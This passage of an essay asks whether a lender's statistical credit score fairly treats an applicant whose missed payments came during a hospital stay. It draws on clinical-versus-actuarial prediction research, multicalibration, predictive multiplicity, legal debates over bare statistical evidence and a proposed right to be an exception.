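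A's letter works in the same way. An officer who finds it reassuring assumes that applicants rarely invent hospital stays, that people who miss payments while in hospital usually start paying again when they recover, and that recoveries like A's tend to last. These are all beliefs about groups, and nobody at the lender has tested any of them.

*Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026), which is about proof of guilt, accepts that all evidence relies on generalisations and that none can single out a culprit. It argues that evidence can still be specific to a case, that a profile is not, and that a profile is therefore no evidence of guilt. This is plausible for crimes, because a crime leaves traces that would probably not exist if the defendant hadn't committed it. But a default that hasn't happened yet has left no traces. Anything the officer learns about A bears on repayment only through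 a general belief about what usually follows from such facts, so Schauer's argument seems stronger for predictions than for verdicts. It still doesn't show that the generalisations behind the score are better than those behind the officer's reaction to the letter. Finding that out requires comparing the two on real cases.

### What the comparisons found

The earliest known comparison dates from 1928. The sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about Illinois prisoners, such as age, type of offence and whether they had ever held a job, and counted how many were favourable. By Recht's account, only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts reoffended after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Prison psychiatrists also made predictions. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*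 (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that they were slightly better than the count at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. The psychiatrists also made no firm prediction for many of the men, whereas the count gave one for everybody.

Sarbin's 1943 study is closer to A's complaint, because the human judges had the kind of background information that a score leaves out. College counsellors predicted new students' grades after interviewing them. They also had each student's aptitude test and school record, another interviewer's notes, tests of personality and interests, and an eight-page form that covered things like siblings, hobbies and whether the student had a quiet place to study. On average, the extra information didn't make the counsellors more accurate than an equation that used only the aptitude test and school record. The equation did about as well as the counsellors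 for women and better for men, where it explained 8% more of the variation in grades.

Another early study used a formula that included human impressions. Wittman (1941) built a scale to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock. Some of its 30 items were as vague as the patient's character type, and Wittman set the weights by judgement, guided by earlier studies. Across all 343 patients, the scale's predictions were right about 81% of the time. The psychiatric staff, who made their predictions at a conference before treatment, were right about 45% of the time. The staff could evidently supply useful observations, but they did much worse when they had to combine them into a forecast.

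Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled the studies of this kind that they could find. Grove and Meehl write that the team searched for studies published in English since the 1920s that used both methods to predict something about health or human behaviour. The team found 136 studies, with 617 separate comparisons. The outcomes included diagnoses, success at work, parole violations and the bankruptcy of firms. No study gave the formula more information than the human judge, and a majority gave the human more. For each study, the team took the median difference between the methods and counted a win for either method only if that difference was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% accuracy.

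On that test the formula did better in 64 studies, the human judges did better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. Mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Grove and Meehl found nothing in common among the eight exceptions, and the judges' experience and professional training made little difference to how they compared with the formula. Recht also cites a 2006 analysis by Ægisdóttir and colleagues that found a similar pattern. Of 48 predictions, 52% favoured the statistical method, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured the clinician.

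So the advantage is very consistent but fairly modest. Grove and Meehl suggest that ties should count in favour of the formula because it usually costs less. That is a good reason for a lender, but it gives A no reason to prefer the formula. The studies also mostly compare the two methods with each other, so they don't settle how well people do when they see a score and may depart from it. Later field studies of overrides address that question.

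### What the result depends on

Recht doesn't dispute the evidence but argues that the rules of the contest nearly guarantee the result. The outcome must come from a short fixed list, such as "repays" or "defaults", the inputs must be machine-readable, and success must be measured as an average over many cases. Meehl openly accepted the first two limits. He thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions, and saw that a clinician might be needed to observe and record a patient's behaviour before any formula could use it.

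The argument is short. Suppose a judge marks each prediction *p* against the outcome *y* (1 for a default, 0 otherwise) with some penalty *S*(*p*, *y*). Everyone with the same recorded features *x* gets the same prediction *p*ₓ. If *n*ₓ of the *N* people have those features and a share *q*ₓ of them default, the average penalty is the sum, over all values of *x*, of

(*n*ₓ/*N*) × [ *q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0) ].

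The group rate *q*ₓ is the only fact here about how the members of a group turned out, so the best prediction for a group depends only on its rate, whatever the penalty. If the penalty is the squared error (*p* − *y*)², known as the Brier score, the best prediction is the rate itself. For A's 1,000 borrowers, predicting the group rate of 18% gives an average penalty of 0.1476, compared with 0.1540 for a prediction of 10% and 0.1525 for 25%.

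Recht calls this "metrical determinism", meaning that the choice of measure determines the best procedure. A different measure can give a strange result. If the penalty is the absolute difference between prediction and outcome, the best prediction for A's group is 0%, because most of its members repay. Predicting 0% gives an average penalty of 0.18, while predicting the correct rate gives about 0.295.

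I would not go quite as far as Recht, who says that statistical rules win almost by definition.

The algebra applies to a human judge who has only the recorded features. In most of the pooled studies, the judge also had other facts and could in principle have used them to distinguish between people the formula treated alike. Empirically, the extra facts rarely helped enough to matter.

A's interests and the lender's differ on the third condition, success on average. Suppose that 50 of the 1,000 borrowers missed their payments because they were in hospital, and that only 4 of those 50 defaulted. Of the other 950, 176 defaulted. A lender that knew this could score the 50 at 8% and the rest at 18.5%. Its average squared error would fall only from 0.1476 to 0.1471, but it would now approve all 50 former patients instead of refusing them. The lender would earn £13,800 on the 46 who repaid and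 lose £6,800 on the 4 who didn't, a gain of £7,000. That is £7 for each of the 1,000 applicants it would have to question. If asking an applicant about missed payments and checking the answer costs more than £7, the lender would lose money by doing so.

The formula is reliable only if the future resembles the past. Recht notes that statistical rules lose accuracy as populations change, which is why technology companies constantly retrain theirs. Medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades, though they become ineffective within years. Meehl ended his book by giving the actuary the final word. Recht refuses to, arguing that people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average.

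### Why an unstable number can still be useful

Barreñada and colleagues found that a patient's estimated cancer risk could vary widely between models that performed equally well overall, but they didn't conclude that hospitals should stop using such models. They admit this may seem paradoxical.

A lending example shows how both can be true. Of 1,000 new applicants, 150 will default. The lender again makes £300 on each loan that is repaid and loses £1,700 on each default, so it breaks even if it approves everybody. Now it adopts a model that refuses 200 people, 60 of whom would have defaulted. It lends to the other 800, of whom 710 repay and 90 default, and makes £60,000. With a second model that also refuses 200 people, 60 of whom would have defaulted, it would make the same amount. But only 100 people are refused by both models. Each model also refuses 100 people whom the other approves,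 so for these 200 people the decision depends entirely on which model the lender chose.

The lender's profit is a sum over all the applicants, so it stays the same if an error moves from one person to another. Either model is well worth having, and the lender has no financial reason to prefer one over the other. Barreñada and colleagues justify prediction models in medicine in roughly this way, and accept that two models may lead to different treatment recommendations for the same patient. They add that a doctor and patient can personalise the decision they reach together, even though the estimate is never personalised.

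The justification is stronger for hospitals than for lenders. A patient who doesn't yet know whether the model will be wrong about them has reason to want the hospital to use it, because patients receive its benefits as well as suffering from its errors. In the loan example, the lender receives the £60,000. Some of it may reach borrowers as cheaper loans, but probably not the applicants the lender refused.

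A developer can also set a model to give no prediction when it has too little data. Barreñada and colleagues mention a minimum equivalent to ten patients per prediction. This wouldn't help A, whose score comes from 1,000 borrowers. The lender has plenty of data about people with A's profile, but none about hospital stays.

### The broken leg

Meehl allowed an exception. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anybody who knows that will put the chance of his going close to zero, and will be right to disregard the table.

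The broken leg is a good reason to override the table's prediction. It is rare, so the records contain too few Fridays like this one, if any, to provide a rate. It affects the outcome directly, by an undisputed mechanism, and strongly enough to outweigh everything else in the table. Anyone can check it. A colleague's impression that Glotz has seemed tired lately has none of these advantages, even if it is true and the table leaves it out.

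Because such exceptions are rare, the pooled studies could also easily have missed this kind of skill. Suppose one case in 200 involves a broken leg. A human judge who spotted every broken leg and matched the formula on all other cases would be more accurate than the formula by at most half a percentage point. Grove and colleagues required a difference of roughly ten points before they counted either method as better, so they would have recorded a tie. Their results are good evidence that human judges don't beat formulas on cases in general, but weak evidence about rare exceptions.

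Meehl worried that people would claim broken-leg exceptions too often, and his remedy was again to count. Suppose an observer declares 100 Fridays exceptions and predicts that Glotz will stay at home on all of them, but only 30 of the exceptions are genuine. On the other 70 Fridays, Glotz goes out at his usual rate, which is 63 times. The observer is right 37 times, and the table would have been right 63 times. The observer would do better than the table only if at least 45 of the 100 exceptions were genuine.

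A's hospital stay is probably uncommon among borrowers with A's profile, A can document it, and the formula omits it, but it doesn't rule out default the way a broken leg rules out a walk to the cinema. It does weaken one of the two facts behind the 18%. If the missed payments aren't evidence about A's reliability, the lender should perhaps compare A with borrowers who use 40% of their credit and have never missed a payment. If 9% of those people default, A qualifies easily. But the illness may also have used up A's savings, so the right figure could be above or below the 15% threshold. A lender that follows Meehl would want to know whether earlier applicants with similar stories repaid their loans.

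### Why finer groups run out

One remedy is to record more facts, including hospital stays, and use finer groups, but the number of groups grows quickly. Twenty yes-or-no features divide people into 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 groups. If the lender has records of 100,000 past borrowers, at least 948,576 of those groups are empty, because each borrower belongs to only one.

Real borrowers cluster, so common combinations of features might still have thousands of records. The groups with no records are the unusual combinations, where we would expect to find many of the exceptions. One record is also too few, because the lender needs around 227 people in a group to measure a default rate of about 18% to within five percentage points. Having that many in every group would require about 238 million borrowers, more than three times the population of the UK, and each further yes-or-no feature would double the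 number.

An experiment in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, by Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), suggests what can go wrong with very small groups. One of their methods, "local patching", adjusts a model's prediction for a person using the outcomes of the five most similar people in a separate set of records. Compared with averaging the original models, it reduced accuracy by between 0.5% and 4.2% on all four datasets they tried, including the COMPAS recidivism data. They suspect that five neighbours were too few.

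### Correcting scores across overlapping groups

Computer scientists have proposed that scores be right on average in many large groups at once, which is less demanding than requiring a separate rate for every tiny group. The large groups may overlap, so one person can be counted among renters, people under 30 and hundreds of other groups. Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum gave this idea its standard form in 2018 and called it *multicalibration*.

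Take a group *G* and a score *v*, and let *G*ᵥ be the members of *G* who have that score. The scores are multicalibrated, with tolerance *α*, if

| (share of *G*ᵥ with the outcome) − *v* | ≤ *α*

for every group in the collection and every score, leaving out any *G*ᵥ that is too small to measure. Ordinary calibration requires this only for the whole population. Multicalibration requires that a score of 18% mean about 18% among renters, among people under 30, and so on through the list.

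A simple loop produces such scores:

1. Find a group and a score for which the difference is larger than *α*.
2. Change the score of everyone in that *G*ᵥ by the difference.
3. Repeat until there is no such group left.

We can run this on the 1,000 borrowers with A's profile, all of whom start at 18%. As before, 400 of them rent, and 25% of the renters defaulted. Of the 700 who have held their jobs for at least five years, 13% defaulted. Suppose 200 people, including A, are in both groups, and 32 of them defaulted. With a tolerance of five points, the loop first raises the renters' score to 25%, because 18% is seven points too low. It then checks the people with long-held jobs who now score 25%. These are the 200 in both groups, and only 16% of them defaulted, so it lowers their score to 16%. A's final score is therefore 16%, and the lender no longer has to choose between the rate for renters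 and the rate for people with steady jobs.

The loop can't go on forever, because each correction reduces the average squared error. If the people whose scores change are a share *w* of the population and the correction is *d*, the error falls by *w* × *d*². When every correction covers at least 1% of people and is larger than five points, the error falls by more than 0.01 × 0.05² = 0.000025 each time. It can't start above 1 or end below 0, so there can be at most 40,000 corrections. (In practice modellers also round the scores, so that enough people share each one, and this complicates the count slightly.)

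Multicalibration resembles Dawid's standard for "valid" forecasts, but it is workable because it checks only groups chosen in advance instead of requiring every possible test. For the same reason, the loop can't correct a score for a group that nobody listed or recorded. People who missed payments while in hospital still get the same 16% as the other long-employed renters. That figure is also based on only 200 people, so its 95% interval is about 12% to 22%, which includes the lender's threshold.

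### Using disagreement to find mistakes

The actuarial view still has a problem with predictive multiplicity, in which equally accurate models disagree about a person. It is then hard to say which model is the best guide. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein answered in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2023) that two models that disagree substantially can't both be as good as the data allow, and that the disagreement shows where to improve them.

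Collect all the people to whom model 1 gives a score more than *ε* above model 2's. Let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the models' average scores for these people, and let *r* be the share of them who had the outcome. Then

|*m*₁ − *r*| + |*m*₂ − *r*| ≥ *m*₁ − *m*₂ > *ε*,

so at least one model must be wrong about this set of people by more than *ε*/2 on average. If the set is large enough for us to measure *r*, we can tell which one. We move that model's scores by its average error, which makes it more accurate, and look for the next set. As with multicalibration, accuracy can't improve forever, so the procedure ends with two models that differ by more than *ε* only on small sets of people.

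Suppose the lender tries a second model that also uses bank transactions. It scores 500 of the 1,000 borrowers with A's profile, including A, more than five points below the lender's 18%, with an average of 9%. Of these 500, 60 (12%) defaulted, so the original model is six points too high for this group and the new one is three points too low on average. The lender corrects the original model first, which lowers A's score to 12%, and A gets the loan.

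That is an improvement, and it came from evidence about repayment rather than from a compromise. But the multicalibrated score for A was 16%, which meant refusal. Neither figure is a mistake. One is the rate among renters with long-held jobs, the other is the rate among people whom the second model scored low, and the four-point difference is within the tolerance of both procedures. Neither method gives A's individual risk, because their guarantees cover only averages over groups large enough to measure. A could have almost any risk without violating those guarantees.

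Haghighat and colleagues turned the idea into a procedure for many models at once. They kept the 25 most accurate models for each of their four datasets and repeatedly picked the pairs that disagreed most. In each pair, they moved the worse model partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the average of all 25, and kept the change only if it reduced the error on separate records. They measured disagreement by how often two models differed by more than five points about the same person. Disagreement fell by 99.8% on the COMPAS data and by at least 90% on the other three datasets. Accuracy fell by 0.7% on COMPAS and rose slightly on the others.

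It is less clear that the reconciled predictions fit people better. Haghighat and colleagues compared each prediction with the outcomes of the 30 most similar people in the separate records, and reconciliation reduced the error by only 1% to 5%. They explain that models with the same bias don't disagree, so the procedure has nothing to correct. The measure is also doubtful, because it uses the plain distance between prediction and outcome, which can give 0% a better score than the correct rate for A's group. Simple majority voting, which doesn't change the models, had the lowest error by this measure in all four datasets, probably because voting pushes predictions towards 0 or 1.

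Another of their methods, "outlier correction", deals with people whose outcomes the models confidently get wrong. If the models on average give someone a very high risk and the event doesn't happen, the method changes that person's training record to say that it did, then retrains the models. On COMPAS, this means that some people who didn't reoffend are recorded as reoffenders because the models confidently predicted they would. The reasoning is that such records are noise that makes models unstable. Some surely are, but others may belong to people with the equivalent of a broken leg, and the method can't distinguish the two. It also seems unnecessary for getting the models to agree. When Haghighat and colleagues combined it with reconciliation on COMPAS, disagreement fell by 57%, much less than with reconciliation alone.

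According to Haghighat and colleagues, one benefit of a reconciled prediction is that it is harder to challenge than the output of any single model. If every model available to the lender gives A a score above 15%, A can't object that an equally good model would have approved the loan, but can still point out that none of those models used the hospital stay.

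## The view that each person must be considered as a possible exception

A can complain that the lender ignored the hospital stay without disputing the 18%. Some philosophers and lawyers hold that a rate can be accurate and still be the wrong basis for a decision about one person. Much of their argument comes from the law of evidence, because people often refuse to blame someone based on a statistic when they would accept the word of a witness who is no more reliable than the statistic.

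### Proof by bare statistics

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann imagines a rodeo whose organisers count 1,000 people in the seats, although only 300 paid. The organisers issued no tickets, so no spectator can prove that he or she paid. They sue John, who was there, and offer no other evidence. The probability that he got in without paying is 70%, and civil courts in the UK and US normally require only that it exceed 50%. But courts would find for John, and most people would think that right. If the organisers could win against John, they could win against everyone else in the seats, including the 300 who paid. If a police officer had seen John climb the fence, the organisers would probably win, even if the officer's testimony also made it only about 70% probable that he hadn't paid.

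Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two cases in which a bus causes harm. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company. In the other, nobody could identify the bus, but the Blue Bus Company owns about 70% of the buses in the area. Courts readily rely on the witness, but they typically won't hold the company liable on the basis of its market share alone. Yet a court would blame the wrong company about 30% of the time with either kind of evidence. Lawyers call figures like the market share *bare statistical evidence*, because nothing in them singles out the person or company on trial.

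The psychologist Gary Wells found in 1992 that people without legal training react in the same way. Participants judged a case in which a bus had killed a woman's dog. Some learned that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80% of the bus traffic on that road and the Gray Bus Company for the other 20%. Others learned that an attendant had recorded a blue bus there at the time, but that such records were wrong 20% of the time. On average, both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at 80%. But only 8.2% of those given the traffic figures held the Blue Bus Company liable, compared with 67.1% of those told about the attendant's record. Philosophers such as Ross cite this result, the *Wells effect*, as evidence that ordinary people share their intuitions.

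In another of Wells's experiments, an official testified about tyre tracks. Participants tended not to hold the company liable if the official said that the tracks matched 80% of its buses and 20% of its competitor's. They tended to hold it liable if the official believed that a blue bus was responsible, based on a matching method that was right 80% of the time. Wells concluded that jurors consider whether the truth of the evidence depends on the disputed fact. The traffic figures are correct whichever bus killed the dog, but the official's belief is false if the bus was grey.

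Later researchers suggested other causes. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé found in 1999 that people were less likely to hold the company liable if they could easily imagine that a grey bus was responsible, even when they thought a blue bus was as probable as other participants did. In experiments by Arkes and colleagues in 2012, people who thought it unfair to blame a company without proof of its direct involvement were much more likely to find for the company.

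None of this shows that the participants were right. To justify their verdicts, we would have to find something that a witness provides and a market share does not.

### Evidence with a causal tie to the fact

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, proposes that the missing element is a causal connection. In her example, a taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night. She could not see its colour, but Red Cab operated six of every ten cabs in town. That makes it 60% probable that the taxi was Red Cab's, but the size of the fleet neither explains the accident nor results from it. Thomson describes several kinds of evidence that would be better:

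- A witness says that the cab looked red. If the cab was red, that would explain why it looked red.
- Red Cab gave its drivers a party that evening, which became a drunken brawl. The party would explain why one of them caused an accident.
- A red cab with a drunk driver hit a parked car four blocks further on, soon afterwards. The driver's drunkenness would explain both crashes.

Statistics can also be causally connected to the fact in dispute. In Thomson's example, a rejected job applicant shows that the racial makeup of an employer's workforce differs widely from that of the local population. An intention to discriminate would explain both the difference and the rejection.

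It is harder to explain why a causal tie should matter if it doesn't make the conclusion more probable. Thomson starts with a lottery. Alfred knows that Bert holds five of the 100 tickets, so he can be 95% confident that Bert will lose. He still shouldn't tell Bert "I know you will lose", because Bert might rely on that and throw the tickets away. Someone who claims to know something should have what Thomson calls a guarantee of it, such as inside information that the draw is rigged, and should check more carefully the more the listener could lose. A jury's verdict is weightier than a claim to know, because the verdict itself imposes liability.

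This account explains quite well why A's letter matters. Missed payments are causally tied to a later default if a common cause, such as a low income or carelessness with bills, would explain both. If A missed payments because of an illness and has recovered, there may be no such tie, although 18% is still the correct rate for the profile.

Blome-Tillmann describes a case that is difficult for Thomson. Hannah is the first person to climb the fence at the rodeo, and hundreds of people copy her. The organisers later pick her at random and sue her, with the attendance figures as their only evidence. Her gatecrashing caused those figures, but they seem no better as evidence against her than against John. If Thomson replies that the court doesn't know Hannah started it, then the court has to judge how probable the causal tie is, and Thomson would need to explain why that probability matters more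 than the 70% probability that Hannah didn't pay. Courts also don't always insist on such a tie. *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out that they accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over toxic substances.

### Evidence that is sensitive to the truth

Enoch, Spectre and Fisher offer a different explanation. They call a belief *sensitive* when the person would most probably not have held it if it were false. Suppose you hold one of a million lottery tickets and believe, because of the odds, that it has lost. You would believe that even if it had won, so your belief isn't sensitive. If you believe it because you read the winning numbers in a newspaper, your belief is sensitive, because a winning ticket would probably have matched them. Similarly, if the bus had not been blue, the witness would probably not have said it was, but the Blue Bus Company would still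 have owned 70% of the buses.

This might explain why we hesitate to say that someone *knows* something from statistics alone. But Enoch and colleagues don't think courts should care about knowledge for its own sake. They ask whether you would choose for your children a legal system that convicts only on sensitive evidence or one that convicts fewer innocent people. They think choosing the first would be a kind of fetishism. *Statistical Evidence* (2022) agrees that reasons unrelated to accuracy do not straightforwardly justify a ban on verdicts based on statistics.

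Enoch and colleagues think the better reason for courts to be suspicious of bare statistics is that relying on them gives people poor incentives. If 98% of the crowd are gatecrashers and the court will convict on that figure alone, John will be convicted whether or not he buys a ticket, so he has no legal reason to buy one. In *Does Legal Epistemology Rest on a Mistake?*, the three later describe their theory as only the beginning of an explanation.

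Blome-Tillmann objects that a finding can be sensitive and still seem unjust. Sarah walks past a stadium on her way to the pub, sees people climbing in and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70% of the crowd didn't pay. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her. The finding against her is therefore sensitive, although the evidence is no better than that against John. Another problem is that a false belief can never be sensitive. If courts could rely only on sensitive findings, every wrongful verdict would break the rules of proof, even one reached carefully from strong but misleading evidence. Enoch and Spectre (2019) maintain in *Sensitivity, safety, and the law* that their account can handle the counterexamples.

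Sensitivity also does not fully fit Wells's results. If the bus had been grey, its tracks would most probably not have matched most blue buses, so a finding based on the tracks would be sensitive. Yet participants tended not to make that finding.

The courtroom cases apply to A only by analogy. The lender only has to believe that an 18% risk of default is too high at its prices, not that A will default. Enoch and colleagues accept that some decisions about allocating resources raise no suspicion even when they use statistics. If A has a grievance, it is more that the lender treated A as interchangeable with 1,000 other people than that it found something unproven.

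### What treating someone as an individual requires

Philosophers disagree about what it means to treat someone as an individual, and *People are not coins* (Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues, 2022) summarises several accounts. Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen says it means judging people accurately by using all the relevant information reasonably available. Benjamin Eidelson says we should treat people as partly the result of how they have chosen to shape their own lives. Sarah Moss proposes a "rule of consideration", under which anyone who forms a belief about a person from statistics should consider the possibility that this person is an exception. Defenders of such duties generally accept that other reasons can outweigh them. For example, a doctor in an emergency may use a statistic about a patient's race if doing so makes the treatment more likely to save the patient's life.

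Jorgensen (2021) argues in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law* that the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the benefits and burdens of law. On this view, if some members of a group commit crimes, that doesn't justify imposing extra burdens on the others. Jorgensen thinks more personal treatment is the wrong goal. Algorithms can already tailor a decision to many of a person's characteristics, and the result may be worse for that person. COMPAS uses up to 137 features and is about 68% accurate, but its score still depends on what other people did.

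Jorgensen derives three conditions for any factor that officials use to predict crime. People must be able to control it, they must be able to find out that officials use it, and any extra burden they can't avoid must be outweighed by benefits to the same people. These conditions exclude date of birth, which nobody can control, even though Jorgensen reports that a formula using only date of birth and number of past convictions predicted better than COMPAS. They also exclude neighbourhood and education, because many people have little real chance to change them. Jorgensen considers prediction more acceptable for white-collar crime, where the people under extra scrutiny are usually well off and can bear it more easily.

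These theories treat postcodes differently. If a lender finds that postcodes improve its predictions, Lippert-Rasmussen's account gives it a reason to use them. On Eidelson's account, it matters whether applicants chose where they live. Jorgensen would not let a court use postcodes to predict crime, but her account is specific to criminal law, so it doesn't directly restrict lenders.

The theories differ less over A's letter. Lippert-Rasmussen's standard requires the lender to read it, because the information is relevant and the lender already has it. Under Eidelson's standard, the illness matters because A didn't choose it, while how A dealt with the debt after leaving hospital was A's own doing. If the lender adopted Jorgensen's test of control, it would have to recognise that most people can avoid missing a payment but A perhaps could not.

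Jorgensen also discusses a simpler principle, that we shouldn't harm someone based on a belief that a little more information could overturn. The greater the harm, the more stable the belief should be. The lender's 18% is only three percentage points above its threshold, so one letter might change the decision.

### A person's own past and other people's

Viganò and colleagues think it matters whose data a prediction uses. An insurer could set a driver's premium from that driver's own accident record, or from the records of other drivers of the same age and sex. They argue that only the second method fails to treat the driver as an individual, because it makes the driver pay for what others did. Many people seem to share this intuition. In *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession*, Binns (2018) quotes a study participant who thought it unfair to refuse a man a loan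 by comparing him with other borrowers: "He isn't the same person."

The distinction is partly an answer to Schauer's argument that individual judgements rely on generalisations too. Viganò and colleagues agree, but say that a generalisation can be about one person's behaviour over time.

This works better for drivers with long records than for A. Suppose A has made 22 of 24 monthly payments on time and missed the two that fell during the hospital stay. On that record, A misses about 8% of payments, or none if the lender leaves out the months in hospital. To decide whether to leave them out, the lender has to know how illness usually affects people's ability to pay, which it can learn only from other people's data. The record also can't give A's rate of default, because A has never defaulted. Viganò and colleagues acknowledge that there is often too little data on one person to make a prediction.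 They conclude that predictions from other people's data need a justification, not that lenders must stop making them.

### Manhart and Lockett

Two US Supreme Court decisions from 1978 come close to stating the view as law. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart*, the employer made women pay almost 15% more than men into its pension fund because women live longer on average and so draw pensions for longer. The Court accepted that the average was correct. But many women die younger than the average man, and those women had paid more without receiving anything extra. The Court held that the higher contributions broke Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which protects individual employees from sex discrimination.

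The employer could comply by charging men and women the same, without learning anything about any individual woman. This would make its estimates less personal. *Manhart* therefore doesn't support the idea that fair treatment always requires a finer prediction, nor does it forbid group rates in general. The Court noted that people with lower risks always subsidise people with higher risks when an insurer pools them. It objected to dividing employees by sex, which is quite different from a lender's use of payment history.

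*Lockett v. Ohio* is closer to A's complaint. Sandra Lockett waited in the getaway car while others robbed a pawnshop, and one of them killed the owner. Ohio law required a death sentence unless the judge found one of three mitigating circumstances, such as duress. Lockett's minor role in the killing was not on the list, so the judge could not treat it as a reason to spare her. The Supreme Court overturned the sentence. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes the decision as giving defendants who face the death penalty a right to individualised sentencing. In 2012 the Court extended the idea to life sentences without parole for juveniles.

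Like the lender's model, the Ohio law used a fixed list of facts. *Lockett* required that the judge be able to consider the defendant's own circumstances and act on them, which is also part of weighing a circumstance. The judge could still impose death after considering everything. But the Court emphasised that death is different from other punishments, and a refused loan is much less serious.

### The right to be an exception

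Cen and Raghavan want to extend this kind of protection to decisions that use data, in proportion to the possible harm. They argue that a decision-maker should not presume that a rule suits a particular person just because it is accurate overall. Before harming someone on the basis of the rule, the decision-maker must take due care to rule out that this person is an exception. A quick check is enough when little harm is possible, but when the possible harm is serious, the decision-maker should start by assuming that the rule doesn't fit.

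People also judge exceptions badly, but Cen and Raghavan explain why algorithms need special attention. Developers build and test them using averages, which can hide failures in individual cases. Many organisations may use the same algorithm, so a job applicant it underrates may be rejected by all of them, whereas human recruiters would probably make different mistakes. It is also hard to predict whom an algorithm will fail. The person may be of a type that is rare in the data, the model may be too simple to capture a pattern, or the developers may have used data from another population. The model may also lack the fact that distinguishes two kinds of people, as in A's case.

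They propose that decision-makers consider three factors.

*Individualisation* is how much relevant information about the person the rule uses. Adding information usually helps, but it can leave too few similar cases to learn from. Most algorithms have a fixed set of inputs, whereas a judge can consider unexpected information about a defendant.

*Uncertainty* remains even if a rule uses every relevant fact. More knowledge can reduce some of it, but nobody can know in advance whether a student will find a good tutor or take a part-time job. Cen and Raghavan imagine officials deciding whether to lock up a newborn for life because of a prediction that the child will commit murder. Even a prediction that used everything there is to know at birth would not come close to justifying this.

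*Harm* determines how much individualisation and certainty the decision-maker needs. Cen and Raghavan leave measuring harm to others, and they set no numerical thresholds.

They also distinguish violating the right from making a mistake. If a judge used a coin toss to decide who goes to prison, some decisions would be correct, but the method would be unacceptable for everybody. A careful decision can also turn out wrong without violating anyone's right. The distinction lets people challenge decisions whose accuracy nobody can check, such as a refusal of bail, where the defendant can't prove that they would have come to court.

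Decision-makers would have to justify a rule on all three factors before using it. Someone who objected afterwards would follow steps that Cen and Raghavan adapt from American employment law. The person would first show that the justification was inadequate. The decision-maker could answer that a different decision would have required significant resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person could still win by proposing a better procedure that avoids these problems.

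### What the right would mean for A

How much care the lender owes A depends partly on what the loan is for, since delaying a holiday is a small harm compared with losing a home. If other lenders use similar models, A may be unable to borrow elsewhere. But approval isn't automatically the safer choice, because a loan that A can't repay would also be harmful.

The lender does badly on individualisation. It used two facts about A, and it considered the more damaging one, the missed payments, without the explanation for them. It also faces several kinds of uncertainty. The 18% has a margin of error. The lender could reduce its uncertainty about the effects of the illness by asking about A's savings and income, but it can't find out whether A will lose a job next year.

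If an "exception" is anyone who would repay despite the refusal, about 820 of the 1,000 people with A's profile are exceptions. The lender could never be confident that A wasn't one of them, so it would have to approve everybody with the profile. Cen and Raghavan clearly don't intend this, since they deny that people can cancel a decision just by claiming to be exceptions. A more workable test is whether the lender could reasonably obtain relevant facts, such as the hospital stay, that might bring A's risk below 15%.

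So the lender should read the letter, ask how the illness affected A's finances and let someone with authority decide. It could still refuse A if the answers were bad. If the lender said such checks were too expensive, A could suggest a cheaper procedure, such as questioning only applicants with scores near the threshold. Whether the hospital stay justifies reversing the refusal is a separate question about overruling evidence.

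### Exceptions that companies build into their rules

Some organisations already make exceptions in advance. *Exceptions in the Algorithmic Age* (2026), by Barbara Kiviat, Sara Sternberg Greene and Hesu Yoon, uses interviews with landlords and executives at tenant-screening companies to study how American landlords do this. Both small and large landlords were willing to overlook some problems, especially if they thought the applicant was not at fault or had reformed, or that the problem had nothing to do with being a good tenant. Ari Waldman reviews the study in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship.

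Small landlords often decided case by case. They might phone an applicant to ask about a missed payment or a repossessed car, and they sometimes forgave even serious criminal records if they found the explanation persuasive. Larger landlords worked with screening companies to decide beforehand which problems the software should ignore. They often ignored medical debt, for example, because they could easily imagine how a blameless person might end up with it. They relied on familiar stories, such as that of a student who borrowed for an education, instead of asking each applicant what had happened.

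An exception built into screening software applies to everyone with the same record. Landlords who used algorithms would not excuse past evictions, even though some evicted tenants had done nothing wrong, because the software would then have excused the worst tenants too. They could excuse only problems that the data identified separately. Sympathy for medical debt would probably help A, but only if the records showed the medical cause and not just "two missed payments."

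Elstner and Potthast (2026), in *Uniqueness-Aware Feature Engineering for Representing Humans in Algorithmic Decision Making*, suggest asking people what matters before choosing the features. Each person in the training data, or someone who knows them well, lists the facts they consider relevant to the decision. Developers then keep a feature *f* if the share of people who list it, *p*(*f*), is at least some minimum *τ*:

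*p*(*f*) ≥ *τ*.

A low minimum includes more of what people consider important, but some features will be too rare for reliable predictions. Developers would choose the most accurate model that covers an acceptable share of people's lists on average, and each new applicant would learn how much of their own list it covers. Suppose A lists the missed payments, the credit use, the hospital stay, the recovery and a steady job. The lender's model uses two of these five facts, so it covers 40% of A's list. If only 50 of the 1,000 borrowers list a hospital stay and the minimum is 10%, the new model will leave it out too, but A will know that it's missing. Elstner and Potthast have tried the method only on synthetic data, and it relies on people to list their relevant facts truthfully and completely.

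### The costs of considering exceptions

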